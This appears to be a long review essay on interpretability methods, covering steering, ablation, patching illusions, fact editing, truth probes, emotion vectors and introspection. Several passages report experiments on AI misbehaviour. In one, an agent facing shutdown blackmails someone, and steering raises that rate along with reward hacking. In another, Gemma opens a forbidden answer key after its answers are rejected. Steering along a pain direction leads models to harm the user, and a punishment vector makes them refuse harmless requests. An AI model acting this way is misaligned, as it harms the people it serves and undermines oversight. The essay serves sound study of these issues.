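The effect of steering also depends on the layer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied models that handle text, images and audio, and found that steering an emotion was up to 26 times as effective at the best layer for steering as at the best layer for probing. In one model, steering at the best probing layer had no more effect than adding a random direction. The best probing layer was usually late in the network, which may partly explain the difference, since few layers remained to process the change.

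### Hidden thoughts that may not do the thinking

Some experimental models reason without writing their reasoning down. Before answering, such a model produces a vector, feeds it back in as input, and repeats this several times. Researchers have found patterns in these vectors, called "latent thoughts", that looked like reasoning. When a model called Coconut had to follow links through a graph, its latent thoughts seemed to hold several possible next steps at once and then narrow them down, as in a breadth-first search.

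Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained a control model on the same schedule but gave it fixed, learned tokens in place of the vectors it would have fed back to itself. The control showed the same search-like pattern, so the feedback could not be what produced it. They then removed the thoughts altogether:

| Model | Graph task: accuracy with → without thoughts | Arithmetic: accuracy with → without thoughts |
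|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut with an altered training schedule | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| CODI, trained by a different method | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |

Coconut relied on its thoughts for arithmetic but not for the graph task, where the striking pattern had appeared. The model in the second row shows that a model can use its thoughts without benefiting from them. It did better at arithmetic without them, so they must have been affecting its answers, mostly for the worse.

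Aswal and colleagues argue against concluding that the thoughts were unused on the graph task. Another part of the model might solve the task when the thoughts are missing. They identified the directions in the thoughts to which the model's error was most sensitive and amplified them by up to 100 times. In both Coconut and the control, this changed more answers on the graph task than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that thoughts are used to varying degrees, and that dividing them into used and unused is too crude. The amplification shows that later computation *can* respond to these directions. It is weaker evidence that the thoughts influence answers at their normal strength, especially since copying thoughts from a normal run into a corrupted one did not help restore the right answer on this task. All of these models were versions of GPT-2 small, so larger models may differ.

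Even when a direction influences a model's behaviour, it can be hard to say what the direction represents. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that steering models along a plausibility direction changed their judgements of whether arguments were valid, and that steering along a validity direction changed their judgements of plausibility. The models used something in these directions, but a researcher who tested only how the plausibility direction affected judgements of plausibility would have missed its effect on judgements of validity and interpreted it too narrowly. Sudheendra and Srivastava later applied behavioural and causal tests to representations of validity in *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (2026).

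### When removing a cause changes nothing

Suppose a model stores two copies of a variable, c₁ and c₂, which are both 1 when a text is in French and both 0 otherwise. An output neuron fires if c₁ + c₂ is at least 1. For a French text:

| Intervention | c₁ + c₂ | Does the output fire? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Yes |
| Remove c₁ | 1 | Yes |
| Remove c₂ | 1 | Yes |
| Remove both | 0 | No |

Ablation can mislead when two copies of a component each add 1 to a neuron's input and nothing else makes the neuron fire. If the neuron needs a sum of only 1, removing either copy alone has no effect, so a researcher who ablates one component at a time will conclude that neither copy matters. If the neuron needs a sum of 2, removing either copy stops the neuron from firing, and two researchers who each tested one copy could each credit it with the whole effect.

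Removing components in pairs would reveal the redundancy, but a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and removing pairs would not be enough if there were three copies. Patching in the other direction takes less computation. If the researcher starts from an English text, where both copies are 0, and patches in c₁ = 1 from a French text, the output fires. This is one reason to both remove a candidate cause from a normal run and insert it into a run that lacks it.

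This kind of redundancy exists before anyone intervenes, but networks can also react to the damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed single attention layers from a language model and found that a later layer often increased its contribution to the right answer. The weights were frozen, so the model had not learned to compensate. The later layer computed a different output because its input had changed. Something comparable happens in mice when the opposite hemisphere helps the motor cortex recover, though this takes time.

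Apparent repair can also occur when no other component has taken over the removed component's role. McGrath and colleagues found that some late MLPs reduce the score of whichever token scores highest. Suppose an attention head adds 4 to a token's score, other components add 6, and a late MLP halves the total to 5. Without the head, the final score is 3. The score falls by only 2, as if something had replaced half of the head's contribution, but the difference arises because the MLP subtracts 3 instead of 5. In either case, the change in the output understates the head's contribution.

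### When removing something has side effects

Ablations can also overstate a component's importance. In the invented "goal" or "profit" model, the tense entry was always 1 or −1. Ablating it sets it to 0, a value that no text produces. Suppose a later neuron detects the past tense by checking whether this entry is greater than −0.5. After the ablation, the neuron fires for every text, so the model processes every text as past tense, when the researchers meant only to remove information about tense.

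Setting a unit to its average has the same problem here, because the average of 1 and −1 is also 0. Some researchers instead use the unit's value from a randomly chosen text. That value is normal for the unit, but its combination with the other units' values may still never occur when the model runs normally.

Neuroscientists have found side effects like these in living brains. In *Acute Off-Target Effects of Neural Circuit Manipulations* (2015), Otchy and colleagues studied Nif, a region of the zebra finch brain that sends signals to HVC, which controls song. Temporarily silencing Nif badly disrupted the birds' songs, but the songs recovered within about two days after Nif was permanently destroyed, so the birds could evidently sing without it. Silencing Nif had disrupted song because HVC suddenly lost an input it normally received. After a permanent lesion, HVC adjusted and its activity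 returned to normal.

Ablating part of a language model is like temporarily silencing part of a brain, because later layers keep the weights that suited their original input, without adjusting to the change. A large drop in performance might therefore mean that the component computed something essential, or only that later layers need a signal of a certain size to work properly. The closest equivalent to a permanent brain lesion would be to ablate the component and then briefly train the rest of the model. Quick recovery would suggest that the component was not essential, although the model might also have learned a new way to do the task.

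### The subspace patching illusion

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole activation to change one property and leave the rest alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a single direction can make it look as if a model uses information when it doesn't.

The "goal" or "profit" model needs one more entry to show how. Let h₃ be 0 for every ordinary text, and let the score be 3h₁ + 6h₃. The model still ignores tense. A present-tense finance text has the activation (−1, −1, 0) and a past-tense one has (−1, 1, 0), and both score −3, which means "profit". Now a researcher patches along the direction v = (0, 0.707, 0.707), which mixes tense with h₃:

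1. The difference between the two activations is (0, 2, 0), and its component along v is (0, 1, 1).
2. Adding this to the present-tense activation gives (−1, 0, 1).
3. The new score is −3 + 6 = 3, so the model switches to "goal".

The researcher copied tense from one text to another along this direction, and the answer changed. Tense accounted only for the difference between the texts, while the change in the answer came from h₃, a normally inactive pathway. Patching the whole activation would have exposed the illusion, because it gives (−1, 1, 0) and leaves the score at −3.

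An automatic search is quite likely to find such directions, because it rewards any direction that changes the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues found real examples in GPT-2, including on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that some reasonable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples resulted largely from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The two sides disagree about how common the problem is, but not about the arithmetic above. Comparing the effect with that of a whole-activation patch takes very little work.

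### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues reasoned that if interventions can locate where a model stores a fact, that should be the place to change it. They gave a model a prompt about a subject such as the Space Needle and added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model could no longer answer "Seattle". They then restored one clean activation at a time. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought the answer back. They then rewrote facts by editing the MLP weights in those layers, with considerable success.

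In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the first result explained the second. If it did, edits to a fact should work best in the layers where restoring activations had the largest effect for that fact. They found almost no such relationship. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing gave little sign that the fact was stored, and the tracing results barely improved predictions of edit success based on the choice of layer alone.

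An edit can work without touching the place where the model retrieved the original fact, because each layer adds its output to a shared residual stream. Suppose an MLP in layer 6 adds "Seattle" to the stream. An edit in layer 15 could add a stronger vector for "Paris", and the later layers would respond to the sum. Makelov and colleagues argue that some successful edits rely on the same kind of dormant pathway as their patching illusion.

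Restoring an activation tests whether it carries enough information to bring back the answer, while editing tests whether a change in the weights can override that answer. These are different causal questions, so the two tests can give different results, and Hase and colleagues' result does not show that the tracing was wrong. It does mean that a successful edit is poor evidence about where the model stored the fact.

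### Damaged models and stroke patients

Neurologists have learned a great deal about language from the errors people make after strokes. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared those errors with the ones made by a damaged model, LLaVA 1.6, which has 13 billion parameters and accepts images. They added noise to the model's layers, varying which layer they disturbed, how much of it they disturbed and how strong the noise was. They then gave the model two clinical tests, picture naming and sentence completion.

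The researchers sorted each answer as correct or as one of six kinds of error, such as a word with a related meaning ("goat" for a sheep) or one with a similar sound. They did the same for patients with aphasia, 214 for picture naming and 184 for sentences, and fitted regressions that predict from a patient's mix of errors how badly the stroke had damaged each of 24 brain regions. For every way of disturbing the model, they then:

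1. put the model's mix of errors into these regressions, to get a predicted pattern of brain damage;
2. found the five patients with the most similar errors and averaged their actual damage;
3. compared the two patterns, and checked whether they matched better than the prediction matched the damage of five patients chosen at random, repeating the random choice 2,000 times.

The match was above chance in 67% of conditions for picture naming and 68.3% for sentence completion. Errors in meaning led to predictions of damage in the brain's ventral language pathway, and errors in sound led to predictions of damage in the dorsal pathway, the same pattern seen in patients.

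These figures count experimental conditions. They do not mean that two thirds of the model's layers correspond to brain regions, or that the method locates damage with 67% accuracy. The regressions use only the model's mix of errors, not which layer the researchers disturbed, so if a person invented a mix of errors that resembled a patient's, the regressions would predict damage like that patient's. The researchers also fitted the regressions to all the patients, including the five used for each comparison, which makes a match easier to get.

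The study shows that damaging the model often produces a humanlike mix of errors, which was not guaranteed. Fridriksson and colleagues write that the alignment "does not imply mechanistic equivalence". They present human lesions as an external standard for deciding which of a model's components are necessary for language, but this would work only if the errors depended on where the damage was. The earlier picture-naming study gives reason to doubt that they do, because disturbing random units matched patients' errors as well as disturbing selected ones.

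### Controls that make the evidence stronger

Any large enough change to a model's activations will change its output, so the most basic control is to make an equally large change in a random direction. *Represented but misread* (2026), which examines how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, matched the size of the change in two ways. One version moved the activations the same distance along the control directions as along the authorship direction. The other moved them by two standard deviations of their normal variation along each direction. The two versions can give different results because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a distance that is ordinary in one direction may be extreme in another.

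A random direction is still a weak control, because most random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions contain little that the model uses. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) also tested directions computed in the usual way from shuffled labels, and directions from attention heads that the researchers had not selected. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026), which concerns how models represent who did what to whom, also calls for transferring a real signal for the wrong role. If transferring the signal for "the one who was chased" changes the answer about the chaser as much as transferring the chaser's own signal does, the effect is not specific to the role.

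Researchers who report that an intervention had no effect need a positive control, which shows that it could have had one. *Represented but misread* steered along the direction in which the model's own answers vary, which should change those answers. If it doesn't, the steering method isn't working, and the lack of an effect in another direction can't be used to tell whether the model uses that direction.

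Correctly predicting the new output in advance gives much stronger evidence than showing that the output changed. Damaging a model can make almost any answer wrong, but it is unlikely to produce one particular wrong answer repeatedly. This is why Anthropic's swap of "France" for "China" was more persuasive than deleting "France" would have been. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested such predictions in models that write out their reasoning. Suppose a model writes that a box holds 12 apples and then doubles the number. The researchers replace the activations at "12" with those from a run in which the number was 15, and predict that the answer will change from 24 to 30. In Qwen3 4B, the predicted change occurred for 76.9% of the steps at the most responsive layer, compared with 11.3% when they replaced activations at random positions.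 In the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, it occurred for 54.8% of the steps.

If a model uses a direction, a small push along it should usually have a small effect, a larger push should have a larger effect, and a push the other way should have the opposite effect. *Represented but misread* therefore tested steps of one, two, four and six standard deviations in both directions. An effect that appears only at six standard deviations may come from activations the model never normally produces. An irregular response can also be informative. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features that both of their rankings had selected, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed. The last features had been pushing the answer the other way, which a test at only one size would have missed.

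Researchers can also trace an effect through the network, which begins to show what a component does as well as that it matters. The theory-of-mind study kept its steering in place but reset the queries of certain attention heads to their normal values, to see whether this undid part of the steering's effect. It then inserted the steered queries into a run without steering, to see whether they reproduced part of that effect.

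The last control, double dissociation, comes from neuropsychology. If ablating one set of units harms a model's Chinese and spares its English, the units may be specialised for Chinese, or Chinese may be easier to disrupt. If ablating another set harms English and spares Chinese, the second explanation fails, because each language can't be easier to disrupt than the other. The study of Chinese and English neurons in 17 models reliably found only half of this pattern, whereas Han and colleagues came closer to the full pattern with neurons for different kinds of reasoning. Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has two separate modules. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut damaged an artificial network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. Some damage impaired concrete words more than abstract ones and other damage did the reverse, although the network had no separate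 part for either.

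## When is an internal pattern an emotion or a belief?

After an intervention shows that a model uses a direction, researchers still have to decide what to call it. "Past tense" is a fairly safe label, because anyone can check it against the sentence. "Fear" and "belief" are names for states of mind, and a researcher who applies them to a direction might mean something about the text, about how the model works, or about whether the model has experiences. Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when brain scans became common.

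### Reasoning backwards from a pattern

Photographs of frightened faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. Learning, surprise and attention activate it too, according to *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, so an active amygdala does not by itself show that someone is afraid. Inferring fear from amygdala activity is an example of what neuroscientists call reverse inference, which *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) points out is not deductively valid.

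A reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose a pattern appears in 90% of cases where people are afraid and in 30% of other cases, and that people are afraid in 10% of all cases:

P(fear | pattern) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25

Out of 1,000 cases, the pattern appears in 90 of the 100 with fear and 270 of the 900 without it, so the probability of fear when the pattern appears is 25%. Even if the pattern appeared in every case of fear, that probability would rise only to 27%. But if it still appeared in 90% of the cases with fear and in 1% of the others instead of 30%, the probability would be 91%. Poldrack used a large database of brain-imaging studies to estimate the value of real reverse inferences, and found that poor selectivity particularly limited their usefulness.

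The prior also matters. If the person is watching a snake approach and the chance of fear is already 50%, observing the original pattern raises it to 75%. *When fixing problems kills personal development* argues that some neuroscientists overreacted to Poldrack by treating all reverse inferences as invalid, and this calculation supports that criticism.

One of these numbers is easy to get for a language model, because researchers can run a "fear" direction on millions of texts and count how often it is active when nobody in the text is afraid. The 90% is harder to get, because neuroscientists can find people who are afraid, but interpretability researchers have only texts about fear. They can estimate how often the pattern appears when a model reads about a frightened sailor, but not how often it appears when the model itself is frightened, if it ever is.

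A concept's pattern can also be active for different reasons. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The pattern for that word became stronger in the model's activations. When he told the model *not* to think about the word, the pattern was weaker but often still above its usual level. An active aquarium pattern therefore shows that the model is representing aquariums in some way, but not whether it was told to think about them or told not to.

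### What it takes to represent something

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the three conditions for representation that Millière and Buckner describe into tests that researchers could run. In one of her examples, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that BERT has taken "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation assumes that BERT represents parts of speech, which requires:

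- **Information.** Probes can read parts of speech from the activations.
- **Use.** If researchers make the activations less informative about parts of speech and leave everything else alone, BERT judges sentences less accurately.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation can have the wrong value. If "waltzes" has the value for a verb, changing it to the value for a noun should make BERT accept the sentence.

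The second test is hard because nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Harding therefore requires that the intervention cause errors in every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, without affecting probes for any other property. She accepts that real experiments will only approximate this.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. Whether or not the condition belongs in a definition, testing it requires a demanding experiment, because the researcher has to predict which change will correct a particular error.

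### Does a truth probe read beliefs?

An internal pattern has to do more to count as a belief than to count as a representation of grammar. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

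Truth probes score well on accuracy, at least for simple facts. But researchers can only test accuracy on statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones are largely the same ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe. A probe that detected either of those properties instead of truth would score about as well.

Coherence means that a probe's readings are consistent with one another. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.05, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the probability. Researchers can check coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers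 had trained on statements without the word "not". When they added negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had also trained the probes on other negated sentences.

Those probes may have been poor, or the model may not have had a coherent representation to find. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* proposed that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe, in which case failures in older models would be weak evidence about newer ones. The layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the probes that reversed true and false on negated statements did so only in early layers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probe readings were rarely exactly coherent but usually needed only modest adjustments to become so. Human beliefs aren't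 perfectly coherent either, so Herrmann and Levinstein would not treat small discrepancies as ruling out belief.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's beliefs to work on every subject, from cities to numbers. Truth probes have a mixed record on new datasets, so they meet this condition only in part. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt the condition for practical reasons. A model that tracked truth differently in every domain would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use a probe trained on geography to find out what the model believed about medicine.

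To test whether a model uses a belief, they imagine asking it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. A researcher finds the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes it towards "false". If the model relies on that belief, it should now recommend the newspaper. This is a better test than asking the model whether umbrellas keep people dry and seeing if it answers "False", because beliefs are supposed to guide other decisions. It is also harder to interpret. A liar needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest person does, so the researcher has to know what the model is trying to do before predicting how its answer should change.

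In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), only one of the probes tested found directions that were robust, carried over to other data and influenced the output. So a probe can come fairly close to reading beliefs about simple facts, though most do not. Even a good probe might be tracking how likely or coherent a statement sounds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises this possibility about its own probes but also reports some evidence against it. The researchers trained another probe to distinguish falsehoods that people in a past era believed from falsehoods that those people would have rejected, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's.

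### Vectors for emotions

Researchers build emotion vectors much as they build other steering vectors. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) contrasts a model's activations on text that conveys an emotion with its activations on neutral text and text about other emotions. This gives a direction for each emotion, and the researchers steer the model by adding that direction to an activation at a strength proportional to the activation's length.

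These vectors vary mainly along two dimensions, which correspond roughly to how pleasant an emotion is and how much energy it involves. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that these dimensions can't separate emotions that are similar in both respects.

A vector for desperation could support three claims of increasing strength: that the model represents the *concept* of desperation, as it must to follow a novel; that it is in a state that affects its behaviour as desperation affects a person's; and that it feels desperate. The way researchers build the vectors supports only the first, since a model could learn to recognise desperation in others without ever being in a similar state.

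The best-known evidence for a state that works like an emotion comes from a 2026 study of emotion concepts by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. In one test, a model acting as an agent learns that it faces shutdown and that it could prevent this by blackmailing someone. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. It also raised the rate of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task) from 5% to 70%.

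Jhaveri and colleagues argue that the steering changed neither the model's goals nor its understanding of the situation, so something else about its state must have made the difference, but the figures don't establish that. Being desperate partly means seeing no good way out of one's situation, and the vector may have changed that part of the model's understanding. Or the model may have learned from human writing that desperate characters take drastic action, and continued the story accordingly. Someone who believes in functional emotions could accept that and reply that it makes no difference to the person being blackmailed. If the model's portrayal of a desperate character governs what it does, the portrayal has much of the causal role of desperation.

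A more serious objection is that the researchers produced the desperation themselves by steering the model. An emotion normally arises in response to events and then has several effects at once. *Functional Emotion Without Character* describes fear as a family of states that combine unpleasantness, readiness to act, attention to a threat and a tendency to move on to withdrawal or confrontation. Showing that steering makes a model do one bad thing more often demonstrates little of this.

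Steering a model along a direction can have different effects from prompts that naturally raise activity along it, as an experiment on a "pain direction" by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) shows. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, steering along this direction raised the rate at which models chose to harm the user from 0–4% of trials to 25–75%. A fear vector of the same size had no such effect, so a strong push towards unpleasantness is not enough to explain the result. But when the researchers used prompts that naturally raised activity along the pain direction, the model never chose the harmful option.

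### Frustration without steering

Jhaveri and colleagues looked for a natural effect in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They rejected the model's answers up to seven times, or gave it the same number of neutral replies, and then offered it a chance to misbehave, for example by opening an answer key it had been told not to read. The misbehaviour rate was 49% after seven neutral replies and 65% after seven rejections. Almost all the increase came from opening the answer key.

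Probes for frustration and desperation, trained on separate stories about setbacks, helped predict which runs would end in misbehaviour. After adjusting for the number of rejections, an increase of one standard deviation in either probe's reading multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.3, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. But steering the model towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 points instead of raising it, and steering in a random direction lowered it by 4.2. The researchers steered the model only slightly and regard this result as weak evidence against a causal role.

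One model wrote, "I have exhausted all logical approaches", before turning to the answer key. This could express frustration, or just a judgement that the permitted methods had failed, which would lead to the same action without anything resembling an emotion. Jhaveri and colleagues try to tell the two apart by asking whether several indicators change together, whether the supposed state predicts behaviour in new settings, and whether training that reduces it changes more than the model's tone.

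Gemma's indicators all moved towards distress but peaked at different points. Impossible puzzles made the model's replies sound very frustrated but didn't significantly raise the frustration probe's reading. After a calm final turn, the replies no longer sounded frustrated, but the model still reported negative feelings on a questionnaire. Rejection didn't make the model worse at a separate arithmetic task.

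To test the effect of training, the researchers trained versions of Gemma on its own worked solutions and gave them the same conversation histories as the original. One version misbehaved 16 points less often after rejections, and its probe readings were also lower. But its misbehavior fell by about as much after neutral replies, so the training seems to have improved its behavior in general rather than made it less sensitive to rejection. Jhaveri and colleagues see signs of a family of related states in these results. There is some evidence for that, but it is limited and comes from one model.

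### An axis for how things are going

Emotion vectors come from text about emotions, so it is no surprise that they have emotional effects. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, avoided this by starting from a task with no emotional content. They trained models to move through a maze made of emoji. Reaching a picture of a triangular ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a penalty, and a receipt was neutral. They then averaged the activations for moves that led to each kind of tile and computed two vectors:

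v₊ = a₊ − (a₋ + a₀)/2

v₋ = a₋ − (a₊ + a₀)/2

Here a₊, a₋ and a₀ are the averages for rewarded, punished and neutral moves. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, partly because each formula subtracts part of the other vector's average. Even with no reward axis, three equally spaced averages would give a cosine similarity of −0.5. A more convincing check measures both vectors from the neutral average, as a₊ − a₀ and a₋ − a₀. Equally spaced averages would then give +0.5, but Han reports in *How's it going?*, a summary of the work, that the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

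The main finding is that the vectors also had effects outside the maze. The punishment vector raised the scores of words about failure and impossibility, and it aligned with vectors for negative emotions. Steering with it made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse harmless requests and repeatedly abandon their lines of reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Activity along the axis also differed between correct and incorrect answers, even when the model's confidence was similar.

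These results did not depend on which emoji earned the reward. They also appeared when the researchers applied the vectors from a maze-trained model to one that had not been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training used an axis that already existed, which they interpret as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. They call it functional welfare and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

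There is good evidence that the axis exists before maze training, but it is less certain that it concerns the model's *own* goals. Success, correctness, confidence and pleasant emotions tend to go together in human writing, so a general axis from good to bad might produce the same results. The effects largely remained when ordinary training on example moves replaced reinforcement learning, so they don't depend on reward as such. Han also did not find that trained models came to "like" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, although he had not studied this rigorously. A more direct test would be to ask a model to give wrong answers on purpose. If the axis tracks the model's goals, a convincing wrong answer should then register as a success.

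### Checking a self-report against a known change

A language model's description of its own state is difficult to use as evidence, because the model was trained on many human descriptions of inner life and can produce a plausible one whether or not it is accurate. Lindsey therefore changed a model's internal state himself and tested whether the model could report the change.

He recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for that word. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, answered coherently, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The last requirement stopped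 the model from inferring the answer by reading its own output.

| Test on Claude Opus 4.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept injected at the best layer and strength | Noticed and correctly named about 20% of the time |
| Nothing injected | 0 false reports in 100 trials |
| Random direction injected, at a larger size | Reported in 9 of 100 trials |
| Concept injected during unrelated yes-or-no questions | No increase in "yes" answers |
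| Model told to name a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing | Injection detected in 18% of 50 trials |
| Model asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual | "Yes" answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept |

The unrelated questions rule out a general tendency to say yes. The vector might also make the model more likely to mention dust, with claiming to notice an injected thought being the easiest way to do so. But the model reported injections about as often when it had the option to name any concept, which gave it another way to mention dust.

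A correct report is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a denial is only weak evidence that there was none. If a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials, and the model denies noticing anything whenever it fails to report the injection correctly, a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%. The model sometimes denied noticing anything while the vector was plainly influencing its answer, as when it added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

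Lindsey also changed a model's reports about its own intentions. He gave it a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked about the word, the model normally called it an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector into its activations from before the reply, it more often called the word intentional and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect, so the model's answer drew on an earlier internal state.

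These experiments tie a few self-reports to an internal cause, which ordinary conversation can't do. For introspection, Lindsey also requires that the model represent both the thought and the fact that it has the thought, and he has only indirect evidence of the latter. Success with an artificial injection also doesn't show that a model can report its natural states. Some of the models' answers to injected concepts described emotional reactions, and he had no way to check those descriptions.

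### From function to feeling

Suppose later experiments show that a model's "desperation" arises naturally, has the usual effects and shows up in accurate reports. Whether the model feels anything would still depend on what feeling requires. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, so for them such a model would have at least part of what feeling requires. Others think feeling depends on a body or a particular biology, so better evidence about causal roles would not change their minds.

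Functionalists also have to say which role is enough. The talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* concludes that many evaluative representations in AI systems are candidates for pleasant or unpleasant experience, but that theorists still need a fuller account of how such a state must affect a system's output. A thermostat's signal that a room is too cold is also a kind of evaluation that leads to action.

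In a 2026 argument that Jhaveri and colleagues discuss, Xiao and colleagues object to the measurements themselves, because developers shape both a model and the indicators of its welfare, so ordinary training decisions can create or remove the evidence. A misleading test of coding ability is eventually exposed when the model's code fails, but nothing comparable exposes a misleading test of welfare. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare has an external check, because it has to predict behaviour such as cheating. That is a fair defence of functional welfare, but it doesn't extend to feeling, which could be present or absent without changing any of the predictions.

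*The state of AI consciousness research* expects no single experiment to be decisive and gives more weight to agreement between methods. *AI Wellbeing* reports that several measures of functional wellbeing agree more closely in larger models, and that models try to end bad experiences when they can, though it allows that the models may not be conscious. Such agreement is weaker evidence of feeling than it looks. Two findings that each favour a hypothesis by three to one together favour it by nine to one only if they are independent. A model's self-reports, its tone and its response to an emotion vector all depend on what it learned from people writing about their emotions, and they could agree for that reason alone.

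## What must a mechanistic explanation contain?

Researchers can show that a model uses a direction, and even agree on what to call it, without knowing how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. Philosophers of science have studied the same gap in biology and neuroscience, and some have proposed fairly exact conditions that an explanation of how a system works must meet.

### Parts, activities and organisation

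In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. Millière and Buckner apply this account to neural networks. They mention a mechanical clock as an easy case because anyone can open one and watch it work. In a pendulum clock, a falling weight drives a train of gears, and the pendulum lets a toothed wheel advance by one tooth with each full swing. The gears turn the hands at the right speeds. The same parts loose in a box would not keep time, so a mechanistic explanation needs more than a list of parts.

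Millière and Buckner use the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism to decide what causes what. On this view, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. For example, lengthening a clock's pendulum slows its hands, but pushing the hands round does not lengthen the pendulum.

The temperature of a room can affect a clock's behaviour without being part of its mechanism. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether something is a part. Changing the part should change what the whole system does, and changing what the whole system does should change the part. A gear passes, because jamming it stops the hands and starting the clock makes it turn. Room temperature fails, because warming the room can slow the clock by lengthening the pendulum, but stopping the clock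 doesn't cool the room. The ticking sound also fails, because starting the clock starts the ticking, but muffling the sound doesn't affect the hands.

For many probe findings, we know that changing the prompt changes the activation, but nobody has yet shown that changing the activation changes the answer.

### Why accurate prediction is not enough

In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver set out what a model of a mechanism needs in order to explain anything. Its variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or organisation, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the parts. This formula for the angle of a clock's hour hand, in degrees, does not qualify:

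angle = 0.5 × minutes since noon

It is exactly right for a working clock. But it has no variable for the pendulum, so nobody could use it to predict the effect of a longer pendulum.

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, discuss Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets accurately by adding circles to circles but did not explain why the planets move as they do. Some linguists reject the comparison and hold that the best theory is the one that best predicts how people use language. That standard doesn't help explain a language model, because no theory could predict the model's output better than its own weights do.

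Suzuki and Sugawara also distinguish explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it actually happens. In 1971 Thomas Schelling placed two types of counter on a grid and moved any counter if fewer than perhaps a third of its neighbours were of its own type. Segregated neighbourhoods formed. This showed that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, but it didn't show how any real city became segregated. Likewise, an algorithm that gives the same answers as a language model shows one way to produce those answers. To show that the model produces them that way, researchers have to look inside it.

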